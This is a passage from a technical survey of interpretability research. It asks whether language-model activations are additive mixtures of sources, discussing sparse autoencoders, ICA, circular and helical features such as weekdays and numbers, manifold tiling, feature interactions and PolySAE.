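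Lubana and colleagues propose a Temporal SAE that splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = Dz_{p,t} + Dz_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer predicts the coefficients $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and these coefficients do not have to be sparse. An ordinary sparse encoder then encodes the remainder using the "novel" coefficients $z_{n,t}$. The independence prior applies only to the novel coefficients.

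On Gemma, the new design explained 73–79% of the variance, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65%.

To see what the predicted and novel parts captured, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slow and fast changes over the text. The predicted coefficients had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes and 0.18 to the fast ones. The novel coefficients had similarities of 0.19 and 0.75, and standard SAEs had about 0.35 and 0.54. When the researchers grouped the tokens of a short story by their predicted coefficients, the groups matched events in the plot. Grouping by standard SAE coefficients mostly put repeated words together, such as every "and".

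This shows that standard SAEs miss slow changes in the activations. It is weaker evidence that a slow part and a fast part are separate sources, because the predicted part is a function of the preceding text, which favours slow changes by design, and the better prior did not noticeably improve the reconstruction.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* makes the same argument about images. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. Shuffling the patches of an image, along with their coefficients, leaves the loss of a standard SAE unchanged, so training doesn't favour components that cover an object as one connected region. The component for grass may miss some patches in the middle of a lawn, which other components represent instead. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, neighbouring patches predicted a patch's activation better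 than random patches from the same image did.

The paper's Spatial-SAE splits the coefficients into a smooth part, which the loss encourages neighbouring patches to share, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. This is unsurprising, because the artificial data combined smooth and local parts in the same way as the Spatial-SAE's model. On real DINOv2 activations, its components matched whole objects and regions better for all four types of SAE, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

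## What do circular and curved features do to the mixing model?

ICA and SAEs make different assumptions about the coefficients, but both give every source one fixed direction. The days of the week are the best-known exception. In several language models, the activation vectors for Monday to Sunday lie in order around a circle, so the day depends on the vector's angle around the circle, not on how far it extends along any one direction.

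### Seven points on a circle

The seven days of the week can be placed at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on. If all days are equally common, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½. But they are dependent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. After scaling to variance 1, the average product of their squares is 0.5, compared with 1 for independent signals. Rotating the axes doesn't change this value, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent.

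Kurtosis has no preferred axes either. The projection of a day at angle $\theta$ onto a direction at angle $\varphi$ is $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, and

$$\cos^4(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac38 + \tfrac12\cos 2(\theta-\varphi) + \tfrac18\cos 4(\theta-\varphi).$$

Over the seven days, the last two terms average to zero for any $\varphi$, so the average fourth power is 3/8 in every direction. Dividing by the squared variance, ¼, and subtracting 3 gives a kurtosis of −1.5 in every direction. The data are far from Gaussian, but ICA still cannot use kurtosis to choose between rotations, just as it cannot with Gaussian data. Another measure of non-Gaussianity might favour certain angles, but it could not give a unique answer. Rotating the circle by one day maps the seven points onto themselves, so every solution has six others that are just as good.

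Comon's theorem doesn't apply here, since it covers only data that independent sources could have produced. The mixing equation itself still holds:

$$x = \cos\theta\; v_1 + \sin\theta\; v_2.$$

The directions are fixed and their contributions add. But the two coefficients have no meaning separately, and any other perpendicular pair of directions in the plane would work equally well.

An SAE can also describe the same points by giving each day its own direction. One component with a coefficient of 1 then reconstructs each day exactly, so the circle looks like seven ordinary sparse sources. But a point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday needs two components, 0.555 times Monday's direction plus 0.555 times Tuesday's, even though it represents a single time.

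### Features that do not split

Deciding whether a circle is one feature or two requires a definition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent or form a mixture. Independent parts satisfy $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. In a mixture, $b$ is zero for some of the data and nonzero for the rest. Any other multidimensional feature is irreducible. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breed, with a separate direction for each breed, as one of a mixture.

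Independence is also ICA's criterion, so an irreducible feature is by definition one that ICA cannot separate into independent sources.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them. For a feature in a plane, they find the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of the data that fits in a thin band around a line. A strict definition would be awkward because it would arguably count the seven exact points as a mixture, since a line through any two of them contains 29% of the data. The result also depends on the text. For example, real cities do not fill a rectangle on the map, so their latitudes and longitudes are not quite independent.

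Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two measures. All three formed circles, but a further dimension corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they do not know why.

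They then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. These shifts would not be expected if the days were represented by seven unrelated directions.

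These interventions show that the models read the day from this plane, but not that they work out the answer by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has similar circles, yet it got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding six and eight in base ten and then converting 14 into February. For this it uses features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, rather than every 12. A model can therefore arrange months in a circle and still do calendar arithmetic without using the circle's shape.

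### Numbers on a helix and characters on a curve

Number features with such periods also appear in ordinary sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) model the activation vector for a number $a$ as

$$h = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^T,$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because it combines a straight line with several circles. Since $C$ is a fixed matrix, this is again a linear mixture, but all nine coefficients depend on one number. The circle of period 2 is really a single direction for even or odd, because its sine is zero for every whole number.

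To test the helix, they gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced the vector for one of its numbers with the helix's approximation of the vector for another, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it probably leaves out some of what the model stores about numbers.

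If the helix had only its parts with periods 2 and 5, it would be reducible, because whether a number from 0 to 99 is even is independent of its remainder after division by 5. The circle with period 10 links the two parts, because it depends on both the number's parity and that remainder.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) describes a representation that fits both a curve and a set of sparse directions well. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A single direction can't capture this curve, even though a linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly, with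 an $R^2$ of 0.985.

The curve affects the model's behaviour. Removing these six dimensions from one early layer greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another, within the same dimensions in three neighbouring layers, changed where the model broke the line.

A sparse dictionary describes the curve with ten components. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap, so two or three components are active at a time. Their sums follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the components' directions. This description meets the mixing model's requirements, since the directions are fixed, their contributions add and few coefficients are nonzero. But it uses ten components to represent one quantity, and none of them means much without its neighbours. Gurnee and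 colleagues call such fragmentation a "complexity tax".

### Why representations curve

They also suggest that the curve twists through a few dimensions as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single line would make the counts hard to tell apart.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) adds that extra dimensions let later layers compute more with weighted sums. If a network stores a quantity $z$ as $(1, z, z^2)$, a later layer can compute any quadratic function of $z$ with one weighted sum. If the network stored only $z$, that layer would need a nonlinear step.

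Their main result is that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the feature's values. It assumes that for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Close to zero, $g(d^2)$ is approximately $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so the squared distance between the vectors is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. The length of each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in the feature's value, and adding up the steps makes the lengths of whole paths proportional too.

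In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century appeared along a curve in almost perfect order, but the distances were not proportional to the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, the distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. A logarithmic scale is plausible because people write more about recent years, but choosing it after the first test failed weakens the evidence.

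This theory describes curves but doesn't explain why months form a loop. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to how often words occur together. Word embedding algorithms choose vectors whose dot products roughly match how strongly pairs of words are associated in text. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The four vectors must then form the corners of a square, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

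The same argument works for months if the association between two of them depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of associations unchanged, and the principal components of such a table are sines and cosines of the time of year. If the association falls off exponentially with time, the cosine and sine that repeat $n$ times a year have the amplitude

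$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly it falls off. For any $\sigma$, $a_2$ is more than half of $a_1$. The prediction is therefore a loop that bends out of its plane, not a flat circle. Modell and colleagues saw such bending for both months and weekdays in Mistral 7B, where a two-dimensional plot had hidden it.

Karkada and colleagues also removed all associations between months from statistics for 25,000 words in Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, apart from "May", which the researchers left out because it is ambiguous. Other seasonal words had preserved the order, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The researchers explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes many words more or less likely.

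The time of year is a good candidate for a source, because it exists before anyone writes about it. But the word vectors contain sines and cosines of the time, so they are not a linear function of the time. The proof also covers only word embeddings. Language models show similar shapes, but context changes them. Their representations of the months form a more circular pattern in later layers when the text makes clear that "May" is a month.

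Other symmetries produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) applies the argument to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Transposing or inverting two chords together roughly preserves how often they occur near each other, and the paper uses this symmetry to derive circles on which the major and minor chords interleave. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the chords' embeddings. For months, the average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

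### A sum of curves

If many features are curves, a natural way to save the mixing model is to let each source contribute a point on its own curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define an additive mixture of manifolds as

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, $f_i$ places that position in activation space, and $S$ is the small set of manifolds active at this token. If every manifold is a ray, meaning a fixed direction times a non-negative amount, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that neural networks satisfy this model. They use it to work out what SAEs would do if networks did.

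An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of components can reconstruct every point on it. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions should be enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a manifold lying in a $k$-dimensional subspace if the reconstruction is accurate, some $k$ dictionary directions span that subspace, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is ⅓, which corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees. A dictionary with a direction for each day of the week fails this condition because neighbouring days are only about 51 degrees apart.

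The theorem also relies on an idealised search that can use negative coefficients. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so two directions cover only a wedge of the plane. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two components on a circle, it added a constant offset that placed the whole circle inside the wedge. This would be inefficient in a language model, because both components would have to stay active just to cancel the offset, even at tokens that have nothing to do with weekdays.

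The alternative is tiling, in which different components cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the stretches hardly overlap and each point activates only one or very few components. They call it "dilution" when many redundant components overlap, so that no small group accounts for the manifold.

A test on artificial data used 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each 128-dimensional vector combined points from four manifolds. The test trained TopK SAEs with 512 components and varied the number that could be active from 3 to 25. With few active components, the SAEs used the same components for unrelated manifolds. With many, they spread each manifold across redundant components. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active components, which is puzzling because four manifolds with two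 or three dimensions each need about ten coefficients for an exact reconstruction. Patterns of joint activity separated the manifolds most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active components.

The experiment on a real model used activations from Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour and political bias. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "warm". Five types of SAE mostly diluted these concepts' manifolds. Adding components one at a time kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. For calendar years, some components responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

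Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups without knowing the concepts in advance. They fitted a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of components tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after removing the influence of other components. The model clearly separated the components for colours, days and temperature, whereas the cosine similarity of directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. The model also revealed a set of components for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

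### Can curves explain unstable components?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why SAEs with different random starting weights learn different components. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten components on a circle, its directions spread out around the circle. Another SAE could learn the same ten directions, all rotated slightly, and reconstruct the circle just as well. Their components would not match, even though both SAEs had found the same plane. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found reproducible subspaces for unstable components.

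As evidence, Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types. The SAEs' directions matched poorly, but on inputs from a single manifold, their coefficients described the manifold in very similar ways. This support is limited, because any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately has to preserve its shape, so some agreement is unavoidable. The comparison was also across types of SAE, not random starts of one type, and it does not show how many unstable components belong to curves. Rare features and a poorly chosen number of active components can also make components unstable, so tiling probably explains only part of the instability.

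### Sources with more than one dimension

Some uses of the mixing model clearly fail when features are curved. Curved features are exceptions to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and because of them we cannot assume that each ICA or SAE component is a separate concept.

They do not refute the idea that activations are sums of sources. Engels and colleagues keep the sum and replace each direction with a small subspace:

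$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and the columns of $V_i$ are the directions they use. They describe such features as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions. Written out, this is still $x = As$. The change is that some coefficients belong together.

Source separation can still work at the level of whole planes. Suppose every vector is the sum of a weekday circle and an independent month circle in two perpendicular planes, scaled so that every direction has variance 1. A direction inside either plane has a kurtosis of −1.5. A direction that blends the planes at angle $\psi$ has a kurtosis of $-1.5(\cos^4\psi + \sin^4\psi)$, which is only −0.75 for an equal blend. Searching for the least Gaussian directions therefore separates the two planes, though the axes within each remain arbitrary.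 If only 1% of tokens involve a weekday, every direction in the weekday plane has a kurtosis of 147, so the plane is strongly non-Gaussian but still has no preferred axes. If each plane is treated as one source, the arbitrary rotation within it is as harmless as the arbitrary order and scale of the sources in ordinary ICA.

The more general model is harder to refute, because if features may have any number of dimensions, a single feature that fills the whole activation space fits any set of activations. To be testable, the model must limit both the size of each subspace and the number of features active at once. The examples so far are small, with six dimensions for the character count and nine coefficients for the number helix. But some exceptions may not be curves in small subspaces. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, that represents a token's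 position by concentric layers.

Most of the evidence for curves comes from prompts that vary one concept and keep the rest of the text fixed. These prompts can show the shape of one term in the sum, but they can't show whether the weekday circle, for example, keeps its shape and position when the other terms change.

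## Do features combine by addition?

A feature's shape doesn't determine whether it adds to other features, since a circular feature can add and a feature with a single direction can fail to. If contributions add, changing one feature moves the activation vector by the same amount whatever the other features are. Klindt and colleagues give an example with pictures, in which subtracting the vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball should leave the same "pink" vector as subtracting the vector for an elephant from the vector for a pink elephant.

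The test needs four kinds of input, such as present-tense statements, past-tense statements, present-tense questions and past-tense questions. Suppose their average activation vectors are as follows.

| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Past | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |

The past tense adds (2, 0) to a statement but (3, 0) to a question. The difference is the interaction. With $A$ for past tense and $B$ for question, it is

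$$x_{AB} - x_A - x_B + x_0 = (4,2) - (3,1) - (1,2) + (1,1) = (1,0).$$

If the features combined by addition, this would be zero. The baseline $x_0$ appears because $x_A$ and $x_B$ both contain it, so their sum includes it twice.

An interaction can matter a lot and still look small in the usual statistics. Here the effect of tense is 50% larger in questions, yet the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance among the four vectors, while tense accounts for 81% and question form for 16%.

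### Predicting new combinations

If concepts add, one vector per concept is enough to predict combinations that were not in the data. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,458 dialogue sentences, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark is labelled with genre, theatre name and location. The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts.

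The researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each combination, left one combination out, and used the other 89 to estimate a vector for each concept. They then predicted the left-out combination's average by adding the vectors for its concepts. As a control, they shuffled the labels 100 times. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, and how often the actual vector was among the five nearest to the prediction.

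| Model | Similarity | Similarity, shuffled | In nearest five | In nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Adding concept vectors works much better than chance. But shuffling the labels destroys every relation between concepts and vectors, so the control shows that each concept contributes something without ruling out interactions between the contributions. A stricter test would check whether extra terms for pairs of concepts improve the predictions.

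Some of the success also has little to do with training. In a BERT model with untrained weights, the actual vector was among the nearest five 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps. SBERT, a model for comparing sentences, scored 59% at its embedding layer, before any attention, then peaked at 66% and fell back to 59% at its last layer. SBERT averages token vectors to make its sentence vector, so at the embedding layer that vector is close to a sum over words by construction.

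Guo and colleagues also tried to predict vectors from word2vec, an older kind of word embedding, by adding vectors for roots and suffixes, such as "weight" plus "y" plus "ly" for "weightily". The predictions beat the shuffled control, but their average similarity to the real vectors was only 0.44. Guo and colleagues note that such failures may come from missing or badly chosen concepts as well as from nonlinearity.

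### Interactions inside language models

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the interaction directly in six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged the activation vectors for each word in each role. They then split each average into four parts:

$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}.$$

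Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the part specific to the word in either role, $\beta_c$ is the part shared by all nouns or all verbs, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is the interaction between word and role. To keep noise from being counted as interaction, they computed these parts separately on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common.

In the last layer, the word accounted for 66–85% of the variation among these averages, the noun–verb difference for 4–8%, and the interaction for 10–24%. The interaction was almost absent in the embeddings and grew with depth. A word's shift from noun to verb is the sum of a part shared by all words and a part specific to that word, which is the interaction. The specific part makes up more than half of the shift's average squared length. For nouns used as subjects and objects, the shared and specific parts were about equally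 large.

This is strong evidence against a single "verb" vector that turns any noun into the matching verb. It is weaker evidence against addition, because a noun and its matching verb, such as "a play" and "to play", differ in meaning as well as grammar. The model might represent the differences in meaning with other features that do add, in which case the researcher's labels would interact even though the model's features don't.

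Nonlinear networks can also create small interactions on their own. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class on the next token's scores were additive. They detected an interaction in 45% of runs with ReLU units, compared with about 5% expected by chance, although its typical share was only 0.6% in the widest networks.

Some interactions are essential to what a model computes. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts in which a conference runs from one month to another, and the model must add the same interval to a third month. If the conference runs from January to March and the third month is May, the answer is July. Because the prompts covered every combination of three months, the researchers could split the activations exactly into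 a mean and separate parts for each month, each pair of months and all three together.

The gap between the first two months can appear only in their pair term. If one month is fixed and the other varies over the year, every gap is equally common, so averaging removes its effect. In layers 15 to 17, removing this pair term reduced accuracy the most. From about layer 18, the model depended instead on the three-way term, which by then was organised by the answer. The other two pair terms also had a regular structure, but removing them made little difference. Arora and colleagues found similar results in six other models.

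So the three months do not simply add. But once the model has computed the gap, the gap behaves much like an additive feature. Arora and colleagues averaged the pair term over all pairs of months with the same gap, then added the difference between two of these averages to the activation. The model's answer moved by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months. Twelve gap vectors thus account for much of the effect of the 144 pairs.

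Two other results show why the size of an additive model's errors is hard to interpret. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switched off groups of attention heads in different combinations. An additive formula explained 57.2% of the variance in the effect on the output, and adding interaction terms raised this only to 57.8%, so most of the error came from something other than interactions between the groups. In *The Illusion of Control* (2026), a separate offset for each of four text attributes left more than half the variance of a text encoder's vectors unexplained, but adding an interaction term did not improve the paper's model of those vectors.

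### Position as scale

The clearest case of features that multiply comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A GRU's gates control how much of each new input enters its memory.

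Networks with 512 or more dimensions stored each position in its own subspace. Those with 48 or 64 dimensions seem to use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs and to mark its position by scale:

$$h = s_1 e(t_1) + s_2 e(t_2) + s_3 e(t_3) + \dots$$

Suppose token a has direction (1, 0), token b has direction (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network then stores the sequence b, a, b as (0.1, 1.01). It first outputs b, the largest contribution, then receives b as its next input and subtracts (0, 1), which leaves (0.1, 0.01). Now a is largest, and after the network subtracts it, only the last b remains. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

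Changing the first token from a to b moves the vector by (−1, 1), but making the same change to the third token moves it by only (−0.01, 0.01). Token and position therefore combine by multiplication, so the representation fails the test for addition.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues used an "onion" method. They learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then replaced tokens in the network's memory by adding scaled differences. In networks with 64 dimensions, this worked 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the scale could not vary in the learned way. Replacing the contents of separate subspaces almost never worked. The onion method also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where replacing separate subspaces worked perfectly, so its success alone does not show that a network stores position as scale. The evidence is much stronger in the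 small networks because the alternatives failed and the gates closed gradually.

The onion memory is still exactly a sum, $x = As$, if "a in first place" and "a in second place" count as separate sources. But the 270 combinations of token and position then share only 30 lines in the simplified picture, and the directions of independent sources can be recovered only if no two lie on the same line. Csordás and colleagues also could not recover the sequence with a linear probe, or with a nonlinear one that read all positions at once. Decoders succeeded only if they removed the tokens one by one.

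This solution suits a GRU particularly well. Its gates can shrink later inputs gradually, the whole sequence must pass through one vector, and the network receives its own outputs as inputs, which lets it remove each layer. Equally small GRUs stored positions in separate subspaces when they did not receive their own outputs, so limited space alone does not produce an onion representation.

A transformer has less need for an onion representation, because attention can look up the vectors of earlier tokens directly. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such representations but did not test this. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists them only for GRUs. Transformers do multiply in other ways, for example when normalisation rescales the vector.

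### Adding products to the decoder

An SAE can allow for interactions if its decoder multiplies coefficients as well as adding them. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder and reconstruct the activation as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \text{products of three},$$

where $z_i$ is the coefficient of component $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The vector $b_{ij}$ is an extra contribution that appears when components $i$ and $j$ are active together. Their leading example is "Starbucks", which activates a component for stars and another for coffee. An ordinary SAE can only add the two directions or give the company a component of its own. A separate vector for every pair would take far too many parameters, so PolySAE builds all of them from 64 or 128 shared directions. This makes an SAE for GPT-2 about 3% larger.

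If activations contained strong interactions of this kind, adding the products should reduce the reconstruction error. In 12 comparisons across four language models, the error was higher with products in seven, lower in three and the same to two decimal places in two. A PolySAE with its product terms set to zero is an ordinary SAE, so the best possible PolySAE cannot have a higher error than the best ordinary SAE. The higher errors must therefore come from training, but there is still little sign of a large interaction that the additive decoder missed.

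In probing tests, a classifier used only the best component to recognise, for example, a programming language or the topic of a news story. Its F1 score was about 8 points higher on average with PolySAE. With five components, the advantage shrank to about 5.5 points. The classifier uses the coefficients $z_i$ but not their products, so the gain shows that the new decoder changes which components the encoder learns, not that activations contain products.

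The design also makes the shared directions perpendicular, which by itself raised the score on GPT-2 by 2.9 points. Koromilas and colleagues do not include an additive decoder with the same shared, perpendicular directions in their comparison of design choices, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining gain comes from the products.

Some of the products make sense. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 pairs on how well the product matched the combined concept that the two components suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9. But the main causal test uses sums instead of the products. To steer GPT-2 towards "Keystone", the name of a pipeline, Koromilas and colleagues added the individual directions for Canada and oil, $d_i + d_j$. PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 such concepts. This is useful evidence about the directions, but it shows that a sum can evoke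 a combined concept, which if anything favours addition.

### Can a product become a new feature?

As with the overloaded microphone, we can rewrite any product as a sum by including an extra source for the combination. This works even for graded features, because the extra source can have the coefficient $z_1 z_2$, but the other two sources then completely determine it.

Giving each interaction its own direction can make the dictionary much larger. A dictionary of 16,384 components has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Most pairs may not matter. Among the 10,000 most active components of PolySAE for GPT-2, 292,361 pairs had a noticeable interaction, but adding a direction for each would still make the dictionary about 19 times as large. The added directions can also reduce sparsity. If 64 components are active and every pair of them interacts, another 2,016 sources are active.

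Relabelling a combination as a new source also means the model can no longer predict it from the existing ones. With 47 concept vectors, Guo and colleagues could predict a combination they had left out. If every combination had its own vector, the fit would be perfect, but the other 89 vectors couldn't be used to predict the missing one. The new source may also be less meaningful than the old ones. A "star and coffee" source describes Starbucks only if it excludes coffee shops with star ratings.

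Sometimes the new feature is useful enough to justify adding it. The gap between two months is a good example, because a few vectors cover many pairs and carry over from hours to months. Relabelling the onion makes the description worse, because it replaces 30 token vectors and nine scales with 270 sources that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who relabels an interaction should therefore show that the new source predicts something beyond the cases that prompted it. Whether the network represents "Starbucks" as one unit or as a combination is a separate question about which sources are genuine.

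### Objects that hide one another

Sparse coding has long worked well on data whose sources do not add, such as photographs, where an object in front hides what is behind it. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0 when the scene is empty, 5 with only the front object and 3 with only the back one. With both objects present, its brightness is still 5, so the interaction is 5 − 5 − 3 + 0 = −3.

Yet when Olshausen and Field fitted an additive sparse model to photographs, it learned small, oriented edge detectors. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, these closely resemble the receptive fields (the patterns a cell responds to) of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. ICA gives similar results, but *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of cells in macaques.

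Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, tested whether assuming the wrong combination rule matters. They compared an additive model of images with an otherwise identical one in which components hide each other. Each model learned its own components, sparsity and noise level. Both learned many edge-like components, but the model with occlusion described the images much more sparsely, and its components overall differed significantly from the additive model's.

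Useful components are therefore poor evidence that the underlying causes add. The edges that the additive model found are real and informative, but they are not the objects that made up the scene. Interpretable SAE components could likewise describe regularities in activations without being the sources of a mixture. However, the image example does not show that language model activations do not add, because the residual stream adds the outputs of its blocks, whereas a camera does not add objects together. A network can also represent a non-additive scene more additively than the pixels do, as Klindt and colleagues found for pictures of an elephant and a ball.

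The comparison by Bornschein and colleagues suggests that a better combination rule for a language model's features should allow a sparser description at the same error, or a lower error at the same sparsity. PolySAE is the closest equivalent for language models so far. Its main comparisons fixed the number of active components at 64, so a better rule should have lowered the error. In most cases, PolySAE's rule did not. This counts against strong interactions of the form PolySAE can learn, but PolySAE could have missed a rule as different from multiplication as occlusion.

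## What could a genuine source be when nothing was physically mixed?

Even if a component has a fixed direction, adds to the others and reappears in every training run, it may still be unclear what it would mean to call it a source. The meaning is clear for voices in a room because anyone can check them without the algorithm. If ICA extracts a signal from two microphones, we can give each speaker a separate recorder and compare the signal with those recordings. If it matches neither speaker, ICA was wrong, no matter how non-Gaussian its components are.

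Researchers can't make such a check on an activation vector, because they can read every number in it but have no separate list of sources to compare its components with. Anyone who calls a component genuine therefore has to say what makes it so. The table gives four possible answers.

| A genuine source is | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| a factor in the process that produced the text | The component follows the factor when someone sets it separately, for example by asking for the same story in two languages | The component changes while the factor stays the same |
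| a variable that the network's later computation uses | Changing only this component changes the output as predicted | Removing it makes no difference to anything later |
| a term in the most economical description of the activations | The description gets longer without it | A different dictionary gives a shorter description |
| a component that recurs across networks and data | Separately trained networks have a matching component | Only one network, or one training run, has it |

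A factor behind the text is the closest equivalent to a speaker in the room. Under the conditions of the recovery theorems, training can make activations a linear function of such factors. Some factors, such as the language or date of a text, are recorded, while others, such as whether the writer was being sarcastic, require judgement. But this meaning excludes much of what a network computes. In the prompts about conferences, the gap between two months was one of the most important variables in the computation, although the text never mentions it. Smith's example of a counter for an internal loop would correspond to nothing in the text.

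The other three meanings avoid this problem, but they can contradict one another.

### Red squares and blue circles

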